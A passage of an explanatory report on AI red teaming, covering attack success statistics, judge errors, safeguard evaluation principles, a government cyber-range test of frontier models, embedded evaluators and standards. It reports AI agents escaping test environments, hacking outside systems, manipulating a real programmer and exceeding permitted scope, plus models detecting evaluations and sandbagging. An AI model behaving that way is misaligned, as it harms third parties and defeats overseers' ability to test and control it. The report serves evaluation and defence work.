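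The 3/*n* rule is also less informative when the chance of success varies between goals. Suppose a team tries each of 100 goals three times and never succeeds. With 300 failures, the upper bound on the average success rate is about 1 per cent. But the team has only three failures for any single goal, and the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63 per cent. The low average could therefore hide a high success rate on a serious goal, such as emptying the shop's bank account.

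The other assumption is that attempts are independent, but they can depend on each other in two opposite ways. If a tester sends the same blocked message 1,000 times, they learn little more from the 1,000 failures than from the first few. The first formula then overstates the attacker's chances, and 3/*n* gives a bound that is far too low, because the test provides much less evidence than *n* independent attempts would.

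An attacker who learns has the opposite effect on the first formula, which would underestimate the attacker's success because it uses the success rate of first attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave two attackers the same number of queries. One started afresh every time, while the other could see how its earlier attempts had gone. The second achieved more of its goals, and its lead tended to grow with the number of queries. This separates the effect of learning from the effect of repetition, which the comparison with a single template couldn't do.

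Learning also undermines the 3/*n* rule, because an attacker may use a long run of failures to work out how to succeed. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract protected information in campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest safeguards that relied on the model withstood 247 to 277 rounds before failing. If a team had stopped after 240 rounds without a success, the rule would have given an upper bound of 1.25 per cent on the attack success rate, shortly before the attacker succeeded.

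In the same experiments, a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule, its true leak rate is below 0.02 per cent. But the attacks came from one automated system that used a little over 40 strategies, so many of them must have been similar. A cautious tester might count 40 strategies as 40 attempts, which gives a bound of 7.5 per cent. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, but neither covers strategies that the system did not try.

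### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far depend on the tester knowing which attempts succeeded. When there are thousands of attempts, an AI judge usually decides this.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 1 per cent, 10 succeed and 990 fail. The judge correctly flags 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the failures.

| | Attempts | Judge flags as successes |
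|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 10 | 9 |
| Real failures | 990 | About 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 39 |

The team reports a success rate of about 3.9 per cent, nearly four times the true rate, because about three quarters of the attempts flagged as successful had actually failed. The judge would still look excellent in a report, since it classifies about 97 per cent of all attempts correctly.

Hofer and colleagues measured a judge with the same problem. On attacks against GPT-5, it caught every success and was right 86 per cent of the time overall, but only 29 per cent of the attempts it flagged as successes had worked. They could measure this because AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. Testers of agents should use such a check where they can, although it isn't perfect either. In the 2025 contest, the organisers needed people to settle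 some appeals against the automatic verdicts.

False flags distort results even more when a team counts every goal reached at least once. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at a goal it cannot reach. If the judge has an independent 3 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each failure as a success, the team has a 95 per cent chance of counting the goal as reached.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-flag rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. In the example, (3.87 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3) gives 1 per cent again. But if the team had estimated the false-flag rate at 2.5 per cent instead of 3, the result would have been 1.6 per cent. When attacks rarely work, small mistakes in estimating the judge's error rates change the result a lot, so reading all 39 flagged attempts by hand is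 safer. To estimate how many successes the judge missed, the team also has to read a random sample of the other 961.

Geng and colleagues checked 100 random verdicts by hand and found 98 per cent correct. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 25 per cent success rate from a 92 per cent one, but not 1 per cent from 2 per cent.

An attacking program can also learn to exploit the scoring. The attacker trained against StruQ was meant to make the model print a certain phrase, but it learned to raise its score by repeating text many times, which proved nothing about the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

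### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that buyers often can't conclude that a product with a 5 per cent attack success rate is safer than one with a 20 per cent rate. They borrow their argument from statistics and the social sciences.

They treat a success rate as an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attacker reaches a certain kind of goal. To specify that chance, a team must define success, the range of goals, and the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. Two rates can be compared if the underlying chances are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures the chance it is supposed to measure (measurement validity).

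Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a medical example. Nobody would prefer a new treatment because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Researchers have made much the same mistake when comparing jailbreaks. One team reported that its method succeeded for 89 per cent of harmful requests and an older method for 31 per cent. The new method produced 392 replies to each request and counted as a success if any of them was harmful, while the older method produced only one reply. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, 392 replies give a 98 per cent chance of at least one harmful reply.

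They then sent each harmful request, unmodified, to one version of Llama 2 fifty times, with the randomness of its output turned up, and got at least one harmful reply to 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a published comparison had scored 88 per cent on the same requests, and most had scored below 60. The judges were slightly different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims a new jailbreak is powerful should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

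The second requirement isn't met when the test questions don't match the harm. In the same published comparison, the supposedly forbidden requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activity. A model that answered the other nine would look unsafe for giving helpful answers that don't clearly break the policy.

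It also fails when a judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each correctly. On the first system, it identifies 76 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it identifies 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The second system looks much worse, though both are equally safe. In one published case, changing the judge reversed the order of two Claude models. A simple rule gave attack success rates of 24 and 40 per cent, and an AI judge gave 64 and 36 per cent.

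Chouldechova and colleagues accept that one confirmed success is enough to prove a weakness. The retest of the twelve safeguards is strongest as proof that such weaknesses exist. It used different benchmarks for different safeguards, so StruQ's 100 per cent and PIGuard's 71 per cent don't show which is better, and the paper warns against such comparisons. The rise from near zero to above 90 per cent also compares results from a single template with results from hundreds of queries. But real attackers can make hundreds of queries too, so the higher figure is closer to what a system's owner needs to know.

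### What a guide should require

Under the Japanese guide, testers should repeat attacks and set the number of repetitions beforehand, and OWASP's manual includes a measure of success within *k* attempts. Both help, but readers need four more pieces of information to interpret a success rate.

A red-teaming report should state the attacker's budget, meaning the number of queries and the computing cost or working hours, and who or what did the attacking. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in some tests and 66 per cent in others, depending on the attacker and the number of attempts, so "resisted 100 per cent" means little without the name of the attacking model. Naming the model won't always allow others to repeat the test, because most researchers withhold their attack programs for fear of misuse, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, but readers can at least tell from the name when a result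 is out of date.

The report should give the number of attempts and successes for every goal, including the goals that nobody reached. Readers can then calculate both kinds of success rate and see whether the successes are concentrated on a few goals. If no attempt succeeded, the report should give the upper bound and describe how varied the attempts were.

To measure the judge's accuracy, the team should have people check every attack the judge flagged as a success and a random sample of those it marked as failures, separately for each system being compared. The report should give the share of real successes the judge caught and the share of real failures it wrongly flagged, because a single accuracy figure can look high even when most of the judge's flags are false.

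The team should report what the attacker knew about the safeguard, what the attacker saw after each attempt, and whether the attacker changed its attacks in response. If the team used only a fixed list of attacks, it should say so beside the success rate.

For the shop's email assistant, a useful entry might read: "We tested 50 goals with up to 200 attempts each. The attacking model had a description of the filter and saw the assistant's replies. It reached six goals. Two people confirmed these successes and checked 200 failures at random, one of which was really a success." If the team recorded about 9,000 failures, one error in a sample of 200 suggests that about 45 of them were really successes, and some of those may belong to the 44 goals that the team counted as safe.

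Not every company can afford this. A small shop could cheaply run a fixed list of known attacks after each update and pay for an adaptive test before it gives the assistant a new power, such as making payments. Until that test, it can truthfully say that the assistant blocked the listed attacks on a certain date, but it has no basis for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed.

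## Frontier models: government tests, outside assessors and the safety of the test itself

The shop's testers wanted to know whether somebody could get past the assistant's protections. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, also need to know what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. A capability test measures this, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the protections.

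### Better guarded and more dangerous

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, looks safer than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in jailbreak tests but more dangerous in hacking tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59 per cent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside assessor Irregular, describes attacks on real software and hardware in which Astra succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent respectively for Sol.

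The risk may have risen despite the improved refusal rate, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards now has a more capable model to use. OpenAI also chose the requests used to measure that rate, and the retest of twelve safeguards showed that such a figure may be a poor measure of how well safeguards hold up against an attacker who adapts.

People testing what a model can do need a version without safeguards, because they may otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology tested models with and without safeguards. Some used a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, however harmful.

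Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI therefore trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them and measured the result. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat the experiment, so the company asked outside reviewers to assess its method instead. It changed the training in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others.

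### Five steps for judging safeguards

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a guide to testing safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The guide therefore doesn't help with other kinds of failure, such as a hotel assistant giving a wrong answer about nuts.

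Its five principles form a plan. Suppose a developer wants to stop criminals from using its model to break into company networks.

1. **State the requirement.** The developer writes down which harm the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what it assumes about those attackers. It might decide that the safeguards must stop a criminal with modest skills and a few thousand pounds, but need not stop a foreign intelligence service.
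2. **Describe the safeguards.** The developer lists everything that is supposed to meet the requirement. That could include refusal training, filters, checks on who opens an account, and a procedure for closing new holes.
3. **Collect evidence.** Red teaming belongs here. The testers should have at least the skills, time and access of the attackers in step 1. The developer records how each test worked and where it was weak, and uses several kinds of evidence so that one bad test does not settle the matter.
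4. **Plan for the time after release.** The developer decides how often to test again, what would trigger an extra test, and what to do if the safeguards turn out to be too weak.
5. **Justify the conclusion.** The developer argues that the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement, and looks for reasons why they might not. Outside critics can help with this.

In earlier advice on testing, AISI gave examples of outside events that could trigger a retest under step 4. Somebody might release new software for building agents, or discover a new way around safeguards. Neither event changes the model, so a developer that tested only after its own updates would miss the new risk.

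Writing the requirement first makes the red team's result easier to interpret. If six experts need three months to find one jailbreak, the safeguards may still be good enough against the criminal in step 1, but they are not if a student finds one in an afternoon. Without a stated requirement, the experts and the student would both report that they had broken the model.

However, the developer writes its own requirement and can choose one that its safeguards already meet. A critic should therefore read step 1 more sceptically than the test results and ask, for instance, why the developer assumed that criminals have only a few thousand pounds.

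AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published after the principles, introduces an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use. In the example, a hypothetical developer has red teamers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards. The developer then works out how many would-be attackers that effort would deter.

Suppose the testers need 60 hours to find a working jailbreak, and the developer usually discovers and closes each one within a week. An attacker whose project takes 13 weeks would need about 13 jailbreaks, or 780 hours of work, and most amateurs would give up. If a newly published technique cuts the search to six hours, the total drops to 78 hours and the developer has to reconsider its conclusion. The estimate of how many people would give up is the weakest part of such an argument, because nobody can test it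 experimentally on real attackers. But the developer at least has to state it, and others can dispute it.

### Zero Energy: a hardened network with nobody on guard

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported on its hardest capability test so far, which used a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, imitated a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

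That network was small and weakly defended. The new one, Zero Energy, is better protected, and its builders did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

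In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the company's Windows computers form three separately managed groups, for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no account on the company's systems. AISI told it to take control of the research computers by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password, and gave it no further help.

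| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

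AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test therefore cannot show whether a member of the public could get the same help from either model.

There were also no people or AI systems watching for intruders or responding to them, although the security software worked automatically. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they worked badly on simulated machines. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

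A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the company's outward-facing computers, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in AISI had planned.

### What follows for real attacks

The test is strong evidence that these models, once they have a foothold, can get through a well-designed network without an expert to guide them. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent, since 0.78^12 is about 5 per cent. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy, with the same setup error. They show that the model can reliably break into that network, but AISI would need to test more networks to find out how often it can break into others.

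GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but it failed 61 per cent of Irregular's hard challenges and all of those in the top category, "Elite". Its success on Zero Energy may therefore not carry over to other targets.

At $168 per attack, an attacker could target 100 companies for $16,800 in model use and could profit even if most of the attacks failed. However, this figure doesn't cover getting such a model without its safeguards, whether by jailbreaking it, stealing it or waiting for an equally capable open-weight model.

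The results do not show that the models could beat a company with alert security staff. A median run took more than 15 hours, which would be long enough for staff to notice something and disconnect the affected machines. The results also do not show how well the models could avoid detection, because the models had no reason to hide from people. Zero Energy was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services, real employees or forgotten old computers. The last two would help an attacker, because employees can fall for a fake email and an old server that nobody has updated is often the easiest way in.

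The institute may also have underestimated the models. It says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI could remove some of this uncertainty by running the test twice more. Correcting the setup error would show whether the models can get in from outside, and adding a team of defenders would show how long the models last before somebody stops them. AISI will also need a harder range, because when two models always pass a test, it can rank them only by speed and cost.

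The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience without waiting for further tests. That seems right, since the network had many of the protections that security experts recommend, and the next attacker may have a better model.

AISI also said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. The rating describes what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI still released both models, so the public depends on the safeguards to keep criminals from using that capability.

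### Who tests and who may publish

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch, and published the results about two weeks after the launch. A week leaves a developer little time to fix serious problems. Outside testers have long worked with nearly finished models and on the developer's terms.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, published by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues in November 2024, describes how OpenAI worked with outside testers. The company chose testers for their expertise, decided which version of the model they would see, and gave them instructions and a way to record their findings. It then turned some of the findings into automated tests. The paper acknowledges that this work is expensive, that disturbing material can harm testers, and that details of an attack can help criminals. It remains useful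 for planning an exercise, but the developer controlled almost everything that mattered to the testers' independence.

A year later, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors, which required them to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. The company said it checked for confidential information and factual errors, and it had allowed reports from several critical organisations to appear. But the contracts treated the assessors' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor whose report OpenAI blocked might not have been free to explain why. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, whatever their findings, and some declined.

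Some reviewers had access to more than the model. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview important employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence it could not publish, so readers would know which ones they had to take on trust.

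Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need to work inside the company while it develops a model. A dangerous model might do harm in internal use, long before release. The danger may also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A tester who receives only the finished model can't examine its earlier internal use or those procedures. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from such access, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

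In September 2026, the leaders of frontier AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work among their staff, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced the first results in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six METR employees access much like its own staff's and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

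OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements for four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test the systems that monitor models.
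- **Transluce** is spending six weeks on site to find out how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **Goodfire** is studying what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The rights to publish have changed more than the list of testers suggests.

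| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | Early versions of models, some without safeguards | Needs OpenAI's written approval |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact narrowly but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

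Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms in detail. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

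The right to describe these limits may matter as much as the extra access. A report of no problems means little if readers cannot tell whether the assessors examined the most worrying part of the company or never got to see it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements support him, since OpenAI and the assessors settle the scope beforehand and METR can set its own priorities only within one training run. Mowshowitz also says that Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and repeats a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. An organisation in that position can do excellent research for OpenAI, but its work doesn't count as an independent check.

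Apollo's assessment has another feature that other guides could copy. It will test four specific claims:

- training did not encourage models to undermine control
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it in internal use
- the company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

A developer can interpret a general finding of "low risk" however it likes. One confirmed attempt during internal use would disprove the third claim, whatever the other tests showed.

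### When the model recognises the test

The older guides barely covered the possibility that a model might notice it was being tested. In December 2026 the UK institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend when it has an opportunity not to.

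A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and if it does, its good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate of misbehaviour in such tests is probably below 1 per cent. But if it suspected a test in 290 of them, only ten runs show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and ten good runs are compatible with a rate as high as 26 per cent. Even those ten may include some in which the model suspected a test without writing it down.

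A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens a bad result much less. GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could recover the administrator's password, whatever it believed about the network. It may have been more willing to attack a network it took for a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of whether it would attack a real one. A failure in a capability test is harder to interpret, because a model might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI let several outside assessors read models' written reasoning, partly so they could spot sandbagging.

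Testers can make simulations more convincing, but models also get better at recognising them. Records of real work are a useful addition because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo's third claim, about internal use, depends on such records. However, the rare situations testers worry about most may never have come up in that work.

A red-teaming report should therefore give the number of runs in which the model's output expressed suspicion of being tested, and the results with and without those runs. If there are hardly any runs without such output, the team has little evidence of good behaviour outside tests and should say so.

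### When the test reaches outsiders

Red teamers work within agreed limits, but an AI agent under test may go beyond them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission planned to investigate (Reuters, December 2026).

One of the victims was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved. As Apollo points out, the incident arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model, so the usual pre-release tests could not have caught it.

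Government tests have had similar trouble. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a model without safety filters tried to manipulate a real programmer. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which Astra exceeded its permitted scope and monitoring had gaps. Gooding writes for a company that sells protection against such attacks, but the UK incident shows that the problem affects more than one developer's models.

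The Japanese guide partly addresses this problem by requiring stop criteria, a list of people to call and precautions to protect the other customers of a rented model. These requirements are mainly meant for a human tester whose damaging command goes too far. A human tester can read the rules and will usually obey them, but an agent that tries to get around them needs limits it cannot bypass.

A test network should have no connection to the internet unless the test cannot work without one. If the agent needs a website or a software library, the team can put a copy inside the network. Somebody who did not build the network should try to break out of it before the agent goes in, and again after every change. Experts spent five months on the Zero Energy range, and a setup error still gave the models access that nobody had intended. That error only affected movement inside the simulation, but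 a similar one at the network's outer edge could have let the models reach a real company.

**Permissions.** The agent should receive only fake accounts, passwords and payment details, which stop working when the test ends. The network must enforce the agent's limits, because the agent might ignore an instruction to stay within them. Outside assessors' access needs the same care, since it may include powerful models. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to publicly available models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they did not reach anything sensitive, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could be far more serious.

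Test runs should be monitored live. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, so a team that only reads the logs afterwards may discover a problem two days late. An automatic control should stop the run as soon as the agent tries to contact anything outside the permitted network, and a person with the authority to end the test should be on call throughout, including at night. The monitoring has to run where the agent cannot alter it. Even if the team silences some alerts inside the test network, as the Japanese guide allows, alerts at the network's boundary should stay on.

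**Notifying third parties.** People attacked by an escaped agent have not agreed to take part in the test and may not know that an AI system was responsible. Before the test, the team should name the person who will warn them and set a deadline for the warning, preferably measured in hours. The warning should cover what the agent reached and when, what it may have copied or changed, and how to undo the damage. The team also has to tell the model's developer and keep the complete logs. In July 2026 METR published a list of questions that outsiders should try to answer after such an incident, along with the access they might need. No one can answer these questions if the team has wiped the test machines.

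Isolating a test makes it safer but less realistic. A closed network with invented employees gives a model more clues that it is being tested, while connecting the network to real services would make the test more convincing but put real people at risk. The choice is fairly easy for capability tests, because a successful attack proves the ability even if the model had identified the target as fake. It is harder to safely test how a model behaves when it detects no sign of being watched. A team can get some evidence of this from records of supervised everyday work, where the agent does real tasks but can't do serious damage.

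## An international standard and legal duties to test

The guides described so far are voluntary. A hotel chain can ignore all of them, or follow one and leave out whatever is inconvenient. With an international standard, the chain's customers and insurers could name a single document in a contract, and a law can let regulators punish a company that doesn't test at all. The standard is still at an early stage, but the European Union already has such a law and is reportedly preparing its first cases under it.

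### ISO/IEC 42119-7

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards for information technology. On 15 April 2025 they registered a project on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, as the seventh part of a series on testing AI. "TS" means technical specification, which is less settled than an International Standard. According to the ISO/IEC project listing, a joint group from two committees, one for AI and one for software engineering, is responsible for the work.

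The ISO/IEC scope statement covers terminology, the identification of risks and routes of attack, methods for planning and running tests, procedures for reporting findings, and advice on when to test during a system's life. Most of this also appears in the Japanese institute's fifteen steps. But the Japanese guide is about language models, while part 7 is meant for every type of AI system, so it must work for a face-recognition camera as well as a hotel's AI assistant.

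The methods should follow ISO/IEC 29119, an older series on testing software, "as appropriate". Part 2 of the AI series (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how the older series applies to AI and describes testing at three levels. For the hotel chain, the organisational level might be a standing policy that engineers test every assistant before launch. At the test management level, somebody plans and supervises the test of one assistant. At the dynamic level, testers run the assistant and see what it does. The series also has templates for plans and reports, so a company that already uses them could file the red team's findings with its other test results, where engineers will look for them.

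The fit isn't perfect, because red teamers are often looking for a failure that nobody has described yet. A software tester usually knows the right result beforehand. For example, a valid booking number should bring up the booking. The older series does allow unscripted testing, and part 7 will need to use this, since some of the successful attacks in the Japanese trial were improvised.

Catalogues still list part 7 at stage 20.00, when a committee registers a new project. The group has to complete a draft that the committee can agree on, and the members then vote on it as a draft technical specification. A full International Standard takes longer because ISO (2026) requires approval from at least 75 per cent of the members voting on the draft, and then another vote on the final text.

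The final draft of part 2 is dated 26 May 2025, according to ISO/IEC (2025), and the finished document came out about five months later, in early November. If the final draft of part 7 went out this month and publication took equally long, part 7 would come out in May 2027, just over two years after ISO registered the project.

### Part 8 and systems that write text

Singapore announced its proposal for a narrower project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on 20 April 2026, at the start of a committee meeting it was hosting for more than 250 experts, according to Indiplomacy (2026). Part 2 had already listed part 8 in November 2025. ISO/IEC puts part 8 at the same early stage as part 7, with a draft from a working group.

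Part 8 covers systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots, summarisers and programs that write code. It combines red teaming with benchmarks. The ISO/IEC proposal describes the two as complementary because a benchmark compares a system with a target fixed in advance, while red teamers use their ingenuity to find new weaknesses.

The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, because governments and companies mostly test that way. It excludes data poisoning and attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's answers. It would also exclude two of Microsoft's case studies, the instructions written on a picture and the old video software that let an attacker reach internal servers. It is less clear whether the proposal covers a false cancellation policy planted among the hotel's documents, which one tester might exclude as data poisoning and another might test as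 indirect prompt injection.

The drafters want companies to be able to compare results, but they do not intend to set a minimum number of prompts. A fixed minimum would suit some products badly. Without one, however, readers can compare two results only if each report states how many attempts the testers made.

### The price of naming no technology

ISO calls part 7 "technology-agnostic", meaning its advice shouldn't depend on how a system works. One reason is that the field changes quickly. In the twenty months since ISO registered the project, researchers have broken twelve published safeguards, OWASP has issued its first list of risks for agents, and Microsoft has added seven failures to its own list. If the drafters had listed the main attacks of April 2025, the list would be out of date before the standard went on sale. Neutral wording also keeps the standard from favouring one supplier's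 product.

General guidance leaves more for the tester to work out. An employee of the hotel may read that she should identify the routes of attack and still not think of hiding an instruction in a restaurant review. Japanese companies had this trouble even with their institute's guides, which are more specific than part 7 is likely to be. The proposal for part 8 similarly says that two existing standards for testing AI give no specific guidance on systems that generate text, because both apply to any type of system.

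Technology-neutral advice is also easy to satisfy. Advice that has to apply to both a face-recognition camera and a chatbot is so general that almost any test will meet it.

ISO/IEC charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of part 2, whereas the guides from Japan and OWASP are free. A large developer can easily afford that, but the owner of a small shop may hesitate to spend it on a document that doesn't mention email assistants.

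### A fixed core with changing annexes

A guide could keep its procedure stable and put the attacks in annexes that are revised more often. A draft guideline in Korean and English is an attempt to do this. It is self-described as an "international guideline", but it is on a personal GitHub page and has no official standing. According to its version notes, a chain of AI agents helped to prepare it by going through research papers, analysing the risks and attacks in them, looking for suitable test data and judging whether the tests were feasible.

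The core is a process with six stages: planning, design, execution, analysis, reporting and follow-up. The annexes hold a library of attack patterns, a table linking attacks to risks, and an analysis of what existing benchmarks cover. The plan is to update the annexes every quarter, and also when any of five listed triggers occurs. The Japanese guide has neither an update schedule nor a list of triggers.

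For the hotel, the core might include a step for listing everything the assistant reads. The latest annex might describe how attackers have begun hiding instructions in tool descriptions. The hotel could then keep its procedure and change only the tests.

The draft's history shows how hard it is to keep a core stable. Version 1.8 expanded the process from 51 activities to 83, and versions 1.8 and 1.9 are both dated 14 February 2026. Such changes may just be normal for an early draft, but anyone who had trained a team on the 51 activities would have had to start again.

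The guide's claims about its own quality need checking too. It reports 79.7 per cent conformance with part 2 of the ISO series and 84.1 per cent with ISO/IEC 29119, but both scores are self-assessed. It gives the number of terms taken from five ISO standards as 202, but the figures it lists for the five add up to 191. It reports that the references to attack patterns in its test scenarios were only 35 per cent accurate before a correction. Agents make quarterly updates practical, but they can add material faster than anyone can check it.

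The design seems sound, and it doesn't depend on this draft. ISO could not easily copy it within a single document, because its members approve the annexes along with everything else. ISO could instead refer testers to lists that others maintain, much as OWASP's manual has testers compare a map of the system with lists of known threats. Whoever maintains such a list would strongly influence what companies test, and some likely candidates sell security products.

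### What European law requires

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act makes red teaming a legal duty for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that they could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

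This article places the duty on the company that develops a frontier model, not on a hotel that pays to use one. It also requires a test of the model, whereas the Japanese institute, OWASP and Microsoft all advise testing the whole system. A developer could therefore comply fully without anyone discovering that the hotel's assistant will give a refund to any guest who words the request a certain way.

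Lawmakers used the phrase "state of the art" to keep the text from going out of date, so the required test gets harder without any change in wording. Since the October 2025 retest of twelve safeguards, a developer that runs only a fixed list of old attacks would have trouble arguing that it meets this requirement. But nobody knows exactly what the law requires until the European Commission or a court decides a case.

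A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act in several ways. If it follows a European harmonised standard, it is presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. It can also follow an approved code of practice or show the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Following ISO/IEC 42119-7 would not by itself create a presumption of compliance, because an international specification becomes a harmonised standard only if Europe adopts it as one.

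### The code of practice

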